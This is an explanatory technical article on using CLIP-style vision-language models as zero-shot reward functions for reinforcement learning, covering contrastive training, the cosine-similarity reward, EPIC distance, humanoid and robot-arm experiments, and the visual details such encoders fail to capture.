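# What zero-shot reward models can and cannot specify: limits set by the vision-language model

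## How an image and a sentence become a reward

A zero-shot reward model is a pretrained vision-language model (VLM) that scores how well an agent's behaviour matches a sentence describing a task. A VLM is trained on images and text together, and "zero-shot" means that it gets no further training on the task or environment. The user writes a goal prompt such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the model's score for each picture of the robot serves as the robot's reward. Much of the research uses CLIP, a pair of encoders (one for images, one for text) that OpenAI released in 2021, though some newer systems use generative VLMs, which produce text. Either way, the reward can reflect only the differences between pictures or between sentences that the VLM detects.

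### Why hand-written rewards are hard

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation of its environment and chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect over an episode, normally counting later rewards slightly less than early ones. Only the reward specifies the task to the agent, so if the function gives high rewards for the wrong behaviour, the agent will learn that behaviour, and a better learning algorithm will only make it learn faster.

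Writing a reward function by hand means turning an idea like "kneeling" into arithmetic on joint angles, heights and contact forces. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) explains that a yes-or-no reward for finishing the task can match the designer's intent but may come too rarely for the agent to learn much, while partial credit along the way speeds up learning but can distort the goal. Designers therefore guess, train, watch the result and guess again, a procedure nicknamed "graduate student descent".

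Published rewards can still give high scores to unintended behavior. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, includes rewards for walking and crawling. The same researchers scripted two policies that collect a large share of those rewards, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. Of the 67 policies they trained, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. *RDA* (2026) describes a similar case in which a humanoid that should push a package smoothly kicks or throws it instead, under both a human-written reward and one written by a language model.

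Learning the reward from people's judgements avoids having to write it as a formula. People compare pairs of recorded behaviours, a model learns to predict their preferences, and the agent trains on the predictions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) point out in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* that the usual online form of this method requires repeatedly training a policy, recording it and asking people for more judgements. A pretrained VLM could spare the user both writing the formula and collecting the judgements, because someone else has already trained it.

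### How CLIP learns to match pictures and captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. CLIP therefore learned what "kneeling" looks like from the text people wrote next to pictures online, which rarely includes details such as the angle of an elbow.

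The image encoder turns a picture into a single vector of numbers, its embedding. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) describes the process for ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP. The encoder takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, relates the patches to one another through 12 layers, and outputs 512 numbers, whether the image shows a crowded street or a blank wall. The text encoder reads at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words) and also outputs a vector of 512 numbers.

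Training is contrastive, meaning that the encoders learn by telling true pairs from false ones. Take a batch of N images with their N captions. The program embeds everything and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, where cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. That gives N × N numbers, of which N belong to true pairs and N² − N to false ones. For image *i* the loss is

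$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\cos_{ij}$ is the similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, and τ is a scaling factor that the program learns along the way. The loss is small when the image's own caption outscores all the others. A matching loss does the same for each caption over all the images, and training adjusts both encoders to bring down the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each step involved about a billion pairings. They had first tried to train a model to predict the words of each caption, and dropped that approach because it learned far more slowly.

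The choice matters for rewards because most of the 32,767 wrong captions in a random batch describe something unrelated to the image. An encoder pair can therefore often pick the right caption by recognising which objects are present. It only occasionally has to distinguish postures or tell which object is on top of another.

OpenAI's original CLIP is no longer the best model of its family. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks image encoders by how well a language model answers questions using them, and versions of the later SigLIP 2 take the top six places. The best averages 55.0 across eleven benchmarks, compared with 49.8 for CLIP ViT-L/14. Higher image resolution accounts for part of that lead, but a SigLIP 2 model at CLIP's 224 pixels still averages 53.1.

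### The CLIP reward and the training loop

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, turn this matching score into a reward without changing it. Write **p** for the embedding of the goal prompt and **v**ₛ for the embedding of a picture that shows the environment in state *s*. The CLIP reward is the cosine similarity of the two:

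$$r(s)=\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}_s}{|\mathbf{p}|\,|\mathbf{v}_s|}$$

The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors and the denominator is the product of their lengths, so only their directions affect the result. Rocamonde and colleagues used this reward to teach a simulated humanoid to kneel and take other poses. Their training loop works as follows.

1. Before training starts, the text encoder embeds the goal prompt once, and the program stores the vector.
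2. The agent acts under its current policy. The simulator computes the new state, and the program puts the transition (old state, action, new state) into a buffer, still without a reward.
3. Once the buffer holds a full batch, 3,200 transitions in the humanoid experiments, the program renders the states as frames and the image encoder embeds them.
4. The program computes the cosine similarity of each frame's embedding with the stored prompt embedding and attaches it to the transition as its reward.
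5. A standard algorithm, here soft actor-critic, draws on the labelled transitions to update the policy. The agent then goes back to acting, for 10 million steps in all.

CLIP stays frozen. The reward model scores each frame separately, so two behaviours that produce the same frames in opposite orders get the same total reward, ignoring discounting.

Speed is a large part of CLIP's appeal, because ten million training steps produce a great many frames to score. *Reward-Zero* (2026) puts CLIP at about 5 milliseconds per frame and captioning by a generative VLM at about 2 seconds. At those speeds, processing 10 million frames one after another would take about 14 hours with CLIP and more than seven months with captioning.

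*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) gives the same formula as the usual definition in work on self-driving cars. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) uses a variant that compares each frame with a list of goal sentences, converts the similarities into probabilities, and gives a reward of 1 only if the wanted goal's probability passes a threshold. This reward also depends on the other sentences in the list, so the choice of list becomes part of the specification. Rocamonde and colleagues offer an optional correction, goal-baseline regularisation, that uses a second prompt for the scene's neutral state.

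A cosine can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but CLIP's scores occupy a much smaller range. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative score and generally found values from about zero to about 0.4. *ReCAST* (2026) attributes this narrow range to the geometry of such encoders, whose image and text embeddings sit in two separate cones. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews competing explanations for this "modality gap" without finding a settled one. Small differences between scores can still matter in the loss because the cosines are scaled up. Radford and colleagues let the scaling multiply cosines by up to 100, and at that setting a difference of 0.01 between two captions' scores shifts the odds between them by a factor of about 2.7.

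So a reward of 0.3 may be the highest the agent can get, and the absolute level carries little information. The agent learns from the difference in reward between frames that meet the goal and frames that do not. If every episode has the same length, adding a constant to every frame's reward adds the same amount to every policy's total and does not change how the policies rank.

### Wrong rewards and failed learning

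A task is specifiable, for a given reward, if people judge that the behaviour earning the highest reward is what the sentence means. This depends on the prompt, the VLM, the camera, and what the agent's body can do. For example, kneeling may stop being specifiable if the camera angle changes so that the legs are out of view, even if the prompt and the model stay the same.

An agent can fail at a task even when the reward specifies it correctly. The reward may be highest for the right behaviour but so flat elsewhere that random exploration never finds that behaviour, or the behaviour may be physically impossible for the robot. These are failures of learning, and more exploration or a different robot might fix them. If the highest reward goes to something the sentence does not mean, the specification has failed, and further training makes the agent's behaviour worse.

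Watching the trained agent does not always distinguish a sound reward from a faulty one. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) show that a sound reward looks bad if the algorithm fails to optimise it, and that a faulty reward can look good. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The reward looks correct as long as the agent can reach A. If the environment changes so that it can't, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

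Rocamonde and colleagues could only guess why some humanoid poses failed. They suspect that CLIP could not tell crossed arms from ordinary standing, which would be a fault in the reward, and that the simulated robot's round feet made standing on one leg very hard or impossible. Researchers could settle many such cases quickly by putting the robot into the correct pose by hand and scoring the frame. A score higher than the trained agent's would mean that the learning fell short, while a lower one would mean that the reward is wrong.

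### Where a distinction can disappear

An image encoder turns the image of the scene into a vector, a text encoder does the same for the sentence, and comparing the two vectors gives the reward. The reward cannot reflect a distinction lost at any of these steps.

If the image encoder gives two frames the same embedding, they get the same reward under every prompt. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searches for pairs of images that come close to this. The researchers kept pairs whose cosine similarity is above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They call these "CLIP-blind pairs", images that are plainly different but have nearly the same CLIP embedding.

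The text encoder can merge sentences in the same way. If "left arm raised" and "right arm raised" had the same vector, the agent would get the same reward for raising either arm. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a second model to rebuild captions from their embeddings alone. With CLIP's text encoder, the reconstructions were less accurate for captions involving relations between objects, which property belongs to which object, counts, and negation. How accurately a caption could be rebuilt predicted how well the full model matched such captions to images.

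The image and text embeddings can also both encode a distinction that their cosine similarity doesn't reflect. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) shows this for scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. A linear classifier could identify the colour of a named object with 95–99% accuracy from the image embedding and 99–100% from the text embedding. But when CLIP chose by cosine similarity between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right 50–56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The CLIP reward is that cosine similarity, so an agent whose goal depends on which object has which colour would be training on a signal little better than chance.

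These text results look better than those of Kamath and colleagues, perhaps because picking one colour from a short list is easier than rebuilding a whole caption. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that the geometry causes the problem. It proves, for an idealised world of objects, attributes and positions, that no space of single vectors compared by cosine similarity can represent basic image content and also correctly handle properties of particular objects, spatial relations or negation. This rules out a perfect CLIP, but CLIP can still be improved. Koishigarina and colleagues improved the matching considerably with one linear transformation of the text embeddings.

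### Margin and EPIC distance

The margin is the difference between the average score of images that meet the goal and that of images that do not. Its size is meaningful only relative to the spread of scores around those averages. Suppose that frames of a kneeling robot score 0.01 higher on average than all other frames, and that both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. A randomly chosen non-kneeling frame would then score higher than a randomly chosen kneeling frame about 36% of the time. If the margin were 0.04, a tenth of the range that Hessel and colleagues observed, this would fall to about 8%. Multiplying all the scores by ten would change neither percentage, because the spread would grow by the same factor as the margin.

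Gleave and colleagues devised a measure that compares two whole reward functions without training any policy, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC distance. It first strips out differences that cannot affect which policy is best, such as a constant offset, and then takes the correlation of what remains over a chosen set of transitions. Rocamonde and colleagues show that this becomes very simple for goal tasks, where people label each frame 1 if it meets the goal and 0 if it does not:

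$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma_{\text{label}}}{\sigma_{\text{reward}}}\times\text{margin}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and the human labels, and each σ is a standard deviation over all the frames together. A perfect match gives a distance of 0, and a perfectly inverted reward gives 1. A reward uncorrelated with the labels gives 0.71, which is the baseline for judging reported distances.

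In the invented example, when half the frames show the goal, the margin of 0.01 gives a correlation ρ of about 0.24 and a distance of about 0.62, not much better than noise. The margin of 0.04 gives a correlation of about 0.71 and a distance of about 0.38. If only one frame in ten shows the goal, the correlation for the larger margin drops to about 0.51 and the distance rises to 0.49. Because the distance changes even though the reward function is the same, distances are comparable only when they are computed over the same frames.

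The choice of frames can affect the comparison. For the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues took frames from successive stages of one training run, the highest-scoring run with their largest CLIP model, and one of the researchers labelled them. If a smaller CLIP model wrongly gave a high reward to a pose this agent never took, that error would not count against it in the comparison.

Correlation also describes frames on average, while a learning agent seeks the frames with the highest reward. Even with the margin of 0.04, about one wrong frame in 44 outscores the average right frame, and an agent that takes millions of steps may well find such frames and stay there. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, provided the chosen transitions cover what the optimal policies would visit. But *STARC* (2023) proves that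 no metric of the EPIC type is "sound", meaning that none guarantees in every environment that a small distance means a proportionately small loss.

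## Tasks that CLIP rewards have taught and failed to teach

Training an agent on a CLIP reward and judging what the agent does tests the reward more directly than any distance measure. Researchers have tried this with simulated humanoids, household scenes, phone screens and robot arms. The clearest successes are body poses and app screens that a person could recognise from a single picture. Some agents failed when the goal looked much like an ordinary state of the scene. In one 2026 comparison, adding a CLIP score to an existing reward made a humanoid worse at five of nine tasks.

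### Eight poses for a simulated humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues worked with a humanoid in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The humanoid comes with a reward for standing up, based on the height of its centre of mass, but none for the other seven poses they chose. They wrote one sentence for each pose and kept the first wording they tried. Their rewards came from the largest public CLIP model of the time. Before training, they recoloured the scene and moved the camera.

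| Goal prompt | What the rater required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "a humanoid robot kneeling" | Both knees on the floor, in balance | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | Seated, knees on the floor and facing outwards, feet facing inwards | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up" | Standing without falling | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | Standing, both arms up | 100% |
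| "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | On the floor, legs stretched out sideways | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | Both hands at the base of the hips, not on the chest | 64% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | One foot on the floor, in balance | 0% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | Arms crossed; hands that only touch do not count | 0% |

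For each pose, the researchers trained from four random seeds and picked the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. One author then watched 100 episodes of that policy, each 100 steps long, and sorted them by whether the humanoid held the pose for none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the time. An episode counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the steps.

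All 100 episodes for a pose come from one policy, chosen from four runs by its CLIP reward. A score of 100% therefore means that the chosen policy learned the pose reliably, but it doesn't show how often a new run would. Any user could choose a policy this way, because it needs no human labels. Rocamonde and colleagues call their protocol very basic and possibly biased, and they published videos so that others could check. A single rater's leniency could easily change the 64% for hands on hips, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 0% and 100%.

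The researchers reworded the prompts, retuned the learning algorithm and applied goal-baseline regularisation (their second-prompt correction), but none of these brought a major improvement on the three poses that fell short. Stronger regularisation made the results worse. The failure to stand on one leg is weak evidence about CLIP, because the robot's round feet could explain it. The failure to cross its arms is stronger evidence, because nothing so obvious about the robot's body rules out that pose.

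Rocamonde and colleagues also tested CLIP rewards on CartPole, a standard task where the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. Normally the episode ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward at every step would teach the agent to keep the pole up just to prolong the episode. The researchers therefore removed that rule and fixed every episode at 200 steps. With the prompt "pole vertically upright on top of the cart", the CLIP reward was highest when the pole stood upright, and the trained agents succeeded 100% of the time at most strengths of the correction. In MountainCar, where a car has to get to the top of a hill, the agents succeeded only after the researchers added realistic textures.

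### Objects in a house and apps on a phone

The humanoid experiments trained a separate agent for every sentence. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, a team at Google DeepMind trained agents that take the goal sentence as an input, so that one agent can pursue many goals, and tested them on goals held out of training. Their reward is the variant that sets the wanted sentence against a list of others. If **v**ₛ is the embedding of the current frame and **p**ₗ that of goal sentence *l*, the program computes

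$$P(l\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{v}_s,\mathbf{p}_l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(\cos(\mathbf{v}_s,\mathbf{p}_{l'})/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole list and τ sets how strongly small differences in score count. The reward is 1 if this probability exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. The team drew the other sentences at random from tasks that an agent can achieve in the same environment, and kept them fixed throughout training.

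An invented example shows how much the reward depends on the list. Let τ be 0.01 and β be 0.8, and suppose a frame scores 0.27 for the wanted goal and 0.25 and 0.24 for two alternatives. The probability is 0.84, above β, so the agent gets its reward. If the list also contains a sentence that scores 0.265, the probability drops to 0.56 and the agent gets nothing for the same frame. The reward is therefore stricter when the listed alternatives are closer to the wanted goal.

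An episode ends as soon as the agent earns the reward, so the agent can't collect it repeatedly by staying put. But if the reward model gives the reward by mistake, the episode still ends and counts as a success.

The experiments used two environments. Playhouse is a simulated home that the agent sees in first person. In "find" tasks, the agent has to locate a named object and get as close to it as possible. In "lift" tasks it also has to pick the object up, and in "pick and place" tasks it has to put the object near another one. AndroidEnv is an emulated phone that the agent operates by touching, swiping and typing. The goal there was to open a named app, first from a set of ten common ones, such as Gmail, Chrome and Calculator, and then from that set plus fifty less familiar apps.

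The agents trained on the CLIP reward alone, while the simulator recorded the true reward. In each family of tasks, the true reward rose with the CLIP reward, and the team did not see it fall while the CLIP reward kept climbing, at least within the training their budget allowed. A gap between the two remained, which the team attributed to errors in the CLIP reward. However, their plots compare the CLIP reward earned in training with the true reward on held-out goals, so some of the gap may come from the agent's trouble with unfamiliar goals.

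Opening an app suits this reward well because each app fills the screen with its own layout and the listed alternatives are other apps. Success at pick and place is more surprising, since that goal depends on where two objects lie. But if the listed alternatives mostly name other objects, a frame that shows both of the right objects may pass the threshold wherever they lie.

### Goals given as pictures and as sentences

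A CLIP reward can fail because the image encoder does not capture the difference between success and failure, or because the sentence describing the task does not specify that difference. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (Cui, Niekum and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that helps to separate these two causes. The researchers recorded a simulated robot arm in a kitchen as it tried, with mixed success, to turn burner knobs and to open a microwave and several cabinet doors. A program then ranked the recorded frames by how well they matched a goal, and the researchers counted how many of the top 25 showed the goal achieved.

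The goal could be a picture of the same kitchen, a photograph from the internet, a drawing or a sentence. The program compared changes instead of scoring each frame by itself. It subtracted the embedding of the starting frame from that of the current frame, did the same for descriptions of the start and the goal, and measured how well the two differences matched.

| Form of the goal | Correct frames in the top 25, one task's recordings | Correct frames in the top 25, all tasks' recordings mixed |
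|---|---|---|
| Picture of the same kitchen | 90.8% | 77.3% |
| Internet photographs | 60.7% | 37.0% |
| Drawings | 41.9% | 16.7% |
| Sentence | 9.8% | 0.0% |

Picking frames at random from one task's recordings would have been right 11.4% of the time, so on average the sentences did not help. They partly succeeded for one of the cabinet doors, where 46% of the frames chosen by sentence were correct, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For the sliding door, only 4% were correct, although a third of the frames showed it open.

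CLIP found frames of the open microwave 94% of the time when given a picture of the same kitchen and 92% of the time when given internet photographs, but only 1% of the time when given a sentence. The image encoder was the same in all three cases, so its embeddings must have contained the difference between open and closed. The failure came from the text embedding or from the comparison between text and image.

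With the internet photographs, Cui and colleagues report a nearly fourteenfold improvement over random guessing. Also with these photographs, a robot that learned a policy from the recordings using the image-based score reached 91% of an expert's performance, compared with 81% for imitating the recorded actions. They restrict the method to tasks in which success changes how something looks, and exclude goals that depend on an object's position.

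### What the successes have in common

A single frame is enough to show that the agent is kneeling, in the lotus position or doing the splits, or that a pole is upright or an app is open. That frame also looks very different from most others the agent produces, and people who write captions often name these goals or describe them in similar words. Two of the humanoid prompts add context that a caption might include, "meditating" and "practicing gymnastics".

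This pattern is a hypothesis drawn after the fact from a handful of successes, but it is consistent with CLIP's training on web captions and with a reward that scores single frames.

Crossed arms also fits this explanation. A single frame shows the pose and the phrase is common, but the arms cover a small part of the picture and the rest of the body is just standing. Hands on hips changes the outline a little more and reached a 64% success rate. Raised arms also leave the legs and torso unchanged, yet the humanoid learned that pose perfectly, presumably because the arms stick out against the background. It is easy to find such explanations once the results are known, so a fairer test would measure the visual change before training, for example as the distance between the embeddings of a standing frame and a goal frame.

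The open microwave counts against the hypothesis. The object and its description are both ordinary, one frame shows whether it is open, and the image encoder registered the change, but the sentence still failed as a reward. These features may be necessary but not sufficient for success. Cui and colleagues also used the original CLIP, a smaller model than the one used to teach kneeling, and their robot arm sometimes blocked the view of the object.

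In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid on nine HumanoidBench tasks that nobody chose with CLIP in mind. Five of the tasks involve holding a posture and four involve moving. One agent learned from the benchmark's own reward, and another from the same reward plus a CLIP score. The figures are average returns over three training runs, and the maximum return is 1,000.

| Task | Benchmark reward alone | CLIP score added |
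|---|---|---|
| Stand | 577 | 729 |
| Balance, simple | 257 | 654 |
| Balance, hard | 92 | 107 |
| Sit, simple | 822 | 294 |
| Sit, hard | 512 | 323 |
| Walk | 511 | 535 |
| Slide | 515 | 163 |
| Stairs | 283 | 45 |
| Run | 648 | 15 |

Running, climbing stairs and the slide task all got much worse, as the hypothesis predicts for goals that a single frame can't show. Luo and colleagues explain that an agent rewarded for looking like a runner will settle into the pose that best matches the word. Walking hardly changed. Standing and simple balancing improved, but results varied so much between training runs that three runs aren't enough to establish the gain.

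The CLIP score should have helped with sitting, a posture with a common name and a distinctive look, but it did not. One possible reason is that the robot has to sit on a particular chair. Luo and colleagues found with their own method that side views worked better for the harder sitting task, and they suggest that the distance between robot and chair is easier to judge from the side. If so, the hypothesis needs to allow for end states that include the robot's position relative to the chair as well as its pose.

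This comparison has limitations. To save time, Luo and colleagues rendered only one episode in nine and trained a second model to predict the CLIP scores, so the agent learned from approximate scores. They also used a smaller CLIP than the one that taught kneeling. Because the agent was trained on two rewards at once, a low return may partly reflect a conflict between them. With the CLIP score added, the average return did not reach the benchmark's success threshold on any of the nine tasks.

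### Humanoids and robot arms since 2024

Later systems have used CLIP scores to teach humanoids a wider range of skills, but they have also relied heavily on other methods. *AnySkill* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2024) first trained a controller to imitate recorded human motion. It then trained a second policy to choose among the controller's movements, with a reward based mainly on the CLIP similarity between the rendered humanoid and the instruction. The controller keeps the motion natural, so the CLIP reward only has to guide the choice of movements. The humanoid could also learn to interact with moving objects such as a football without a separate reward for them, because the objects appear in the rendered image.

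AnySkill's list of skills includes actions such as kicking and jumping rope, but these still fit the single-frame rule because Cui and colleagues rewrite each instruction to describe one specific human pose before CLIP scores it. "Kick" becomes a left leg forward and a right leg moving back, and "jump rope" becomes legs off the ground and waving hands. This supports the idea that a CLIP reward can specify only a single visible state.

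*GROVE* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the same group's next system, adds a second reward that a language model writes as code. This reward sets exact conditions on quantities such as joint positions and speeds, which the researchers argue a VLM's score cannot enforce. On five instructions, GROVE averaged 7.9 for task completion, compared with 6.1 for AnySkill.

GROVE's humanoid also scored higher on CLIP similarity, at 29.0 against 23.9 for AnySkill's, even though AnySkill's agent was trained mainly to raise that similarity. If the two scores are comparable, AnySkill's agent had not found the behaviour that would have maximised its own reward. In that case, some of its shortfall came from a failure of learning, and the added conditions may have helped partly by guiding the search.

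The evidence is thinner for robot arms. *Reward-Zero* tests a CLIP score on frames from six successful simulated episodes, taken at the start, one third, two thirds and the end. The score is 0.7 times the frame's similarity to the goal sentence minus 0.3 times its similarity to the first frame. It rose in 13 of the 18 steps between consecutive frames, and from first frame to last in all six episodes. It tracked drawer opening closely but peg insertion and the stacking of small cubes only weakly, in line with how visible the change was. The rise from first frame to last may have little to do with the goal sentence, though, because subtracting similarity to the first frame raises the score for any change from the starting view.

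*Reward-Zero* then added the score to a hand-written reward for a four-legged robot that walks to a target. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with the hand-written reward alone. Luo and colleagues found almost no overall benefit from adding a CLIP score for ten tabletop tasks with a robot arm. The average success rate was 47% with the score and 44% without it, and the arm succeeded every time either way on three of the tasks, such as closing a window.

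CLIP-trained policies have also run on a physical robot. *CoRe* (2026) compares seven methods on a UR5 arm, including one that trains on CLIP scores. The researchers transferred the policies to the arm without further training and ran each method twenty times on opening a drawer, turning a dial, hammering, folding cloth and straightening a rope. Their method, which learns from a VLM's feedback, did best on all five tasks.

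Here and in *VLM-AR3L* (2026), the plain CLIP reward is a baseline for a newer method to beat. Such comparisons can understate how well it works. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reran the CLIP baseline from an earlier study, RL-VLM-F, using that study's own code, and the agents did better than the earlier study had reported.

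## Visual detail that the image encoder loses

Small differences in pose, contact or alignment often have little effect on a CLIP reward. Shrinking the frame removes some of them, summarising it in a single vector removes more, and contrastive training does little to make the encoder keep the rest. Artificial-looking graphics and a badly placed camera make the problem worse, though in a simulator the user can change both.

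### From frame to vector

Preprocessing shrinks each frame to the encoder's input size, often 224 by 224 pixels. If the frame spans 1.5 metres of tabletop, each pixel covers about 7 millimetres, so a gripper touching a cup looks almost the same as one hovering 5 millimetres above it. On a humanoid that stands 150 pixels tall, a forearm is about 22 pixels long.

The encoder then cuts the image into patches. In ViT-L/14, a larger version of the original CLIP, each patch is 14 pixels wide, so the forearm appears in only a few of the 256 patches. Each patch becomes a vector, and one extra vector collects information from all the others as they pass through the layers. At the end, CLIP keeps only this summary vector.

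Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, measured the effect of the summary step. They tested LLaVA-1.5, a generative VLM that feeds CLIP's patch vectors to a language model, on pairs of photographs that differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another. The model passes if it picks the right caption for both photographs, and guessing would pass 25% of the time. LLaVA passed on 69% of the pairs in one set and 78% in another. When the researchers retrained it with only the summary vector as input, it passed on 9% and 5%. The patch vectors therefore contained detail about the objects' positions that the language model could not recover from the summary vector.

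CLIP chose the right caption for both photographs in only 2% of the pairs in the first set. It chose the right caption for 49% of the individual photographs, so in about 94% of the pairs it must have chosen the same caption for both. Moving the object from one side to the other hardly affected which caption scored higher.

Keeping the patch vectors is not enough to solve the problem. Li and colleagues also trained a version of CLIP that used these vectors and their positions, and its result on the first set rose from 2% to 22%, still below chance. The summary does keep some visual detail, since a simple classifier can recover an object's colour from it almost perfectly. The captions partly determine which details it keeps.

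### What captions teach the encoder to keep

During training, the image encoder embeds each photograph without access to its caption. A photograph of a woman waiting at a bus stop with her arms crossed shows hundreds of details, and the caption may mention two. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that the encoder can best match such captions by giving the most weight to what captions usually mention, which tends to be the main objects.

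In one study, researchers trained five models on captioned images of handwritten digits that varied in properties such as colour, size and thickness. The captions always named one chosen property, which was different for each model, and each model's embeddings became most sensitive to that property. When the captions named more properties of the same images, the bias towards the digit itself shrank. Overall word frequency does not explain the bias, because words for attributes outnumber words for objects in LAION-2B, a large set of web captions. The bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention something when the picture shows it.

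The training loss adds to this effect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, show that in the loss for image *i*, the gradient on a wrong caption *j* is at most

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\exp\left(-\frac{\cos_{ii}-\cos_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

With τ at 0.01, the exponential is about 0.37 for a wrong caption that scores 0.01 below the right one, and about 0.00005 for one that scores 0.1 below. Once the encoders can match objects to nouns, most wrong captions in a batch score far below the right one and contribute almost nothing to further training. *Synthesize, Diagnose, and Optimize* (2023) attributes such models' poor results on finer distinctions to this shortcut of matching objects to nouns.

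Captions for different poses do sometimes appear in the same training batch. If one caption in 100,000 mentioned crossed arms and another one in 100,000 mentioned hands on hips, about 8% of CLIP's batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs would contain both. But the two photographs would probably show different people in different places, and the encoders could use those differences to match them with their captions. In a simulator, the robot, background and camera stay the same, so only the arms differ.

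Captions describe contact and alignment even less often. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, plotted the CLIP reward over a recording of a robot arm opening a door by the best route. Ideally the reward would have climbed steadily, but it was very noisy and followed the arm's progress only loosely. They consider this reward too coarse for fine manipulation and adapt the model with human feedback, so it is no longer zero-shot.

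### Crossed arms and hands on hips

Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that the humanoid had trouble crossing its arms and putting its hands on its hips because CLIP cannot distinguish these poses from ordinary standing. Both nine-word prompts begin with "a humanoid robot standing up", which already describes a robot that simply stands. Most of the pixels showing that robot would also be the same if its arms were crossed.

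The two poses may therefore score almost the same. Suppose that standing scores 0.280, crossing the arms adds 0.003, and turning slightly towards the camera adds 0.005. The reward is still highest for a robot that does both, but the agent gains more from turning than from crossing its arms. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees (2025)* reports a similar imbalance in object recognition, where CLIP relies on the overall label and makes little use of added details such as "fluffy tails".

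The successful prompt for raised arms also has nine words and starts with the same five, so shared words cannot be the whole explanation. Raised arms are easier to see, but the prompt may also have succeeded because CLIP has learned the phrase better or because the robot can find and hold the position more easily.

CLIP showed a similar pattern on human bodies in a test from *PoseScript* (2022), a dataset that pairs 3D human poses with written descriptions. When matching descriptions to rendered bodies, it handled "the person has their arms raised up" and "person sitting" well but failed on detailed descriptions. Its mean recall, which averages how often the right match comes in the top 1, 5 and 10, was 1.6%, compared with about 0.4% for a random ranking of the 1,234 test poses. A model trained on these poses and descriptions reached 45.3%, but it had a large advantage because it received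 the joint rotations directly instead of a picture. CLIP's text embeddings for the descriptions were also unusually close together, so the image encoder may not be the only cause of the failure.

Describing the pose in more detail may not help. Tang and Jacob (2025), in *Language as a Label*, used contrastive models to sort 285 photographs into sitting, standing, and walking or running. When plain labels were replaced with descriptions of body geometry, such as "hips and knees bent at right angles", accuracy fell from 71% to 63% for the original CLIP and from 69% to 57% for the newer MetaCLIP 2. The study used only one wording per class at each level of detail, so some of the drop may come from the particular phrases.

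Researchers could test the conjecture by scoring hand-posed frames. They could render a few hundred each of crossed arms, hands on hips and plain standing, with small random changes in lean and direction. If the frames with crossed arms clearly outscored the standing ones under the crossed-arms prompt, the conjecture would be wrong.

If they did not, a simple classifier trained on the image embeddings would help locate the fault. The image encoder would be the likely cause if the classifier could not separate the poses; otherwise, the likely cause would be the prompt's embedding or the comparison. Repeating the test with photographs of people would show how much of the problem comes from the robot's appearance, and cropping the frames to the upper body would show how much comes from the size of its arms in the picture.

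### Pairs of images that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* provides broader evidence from "CLIP-blind pairs", which are plainly different images with nearly the same CLIP embedding. The researchers searched for these pairs in the image collections ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, using ViT-L/14 as the CLIP model. They inspected the pairs by eye and wrote questions about the differences, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions, of which people answered 95.7% correctly.

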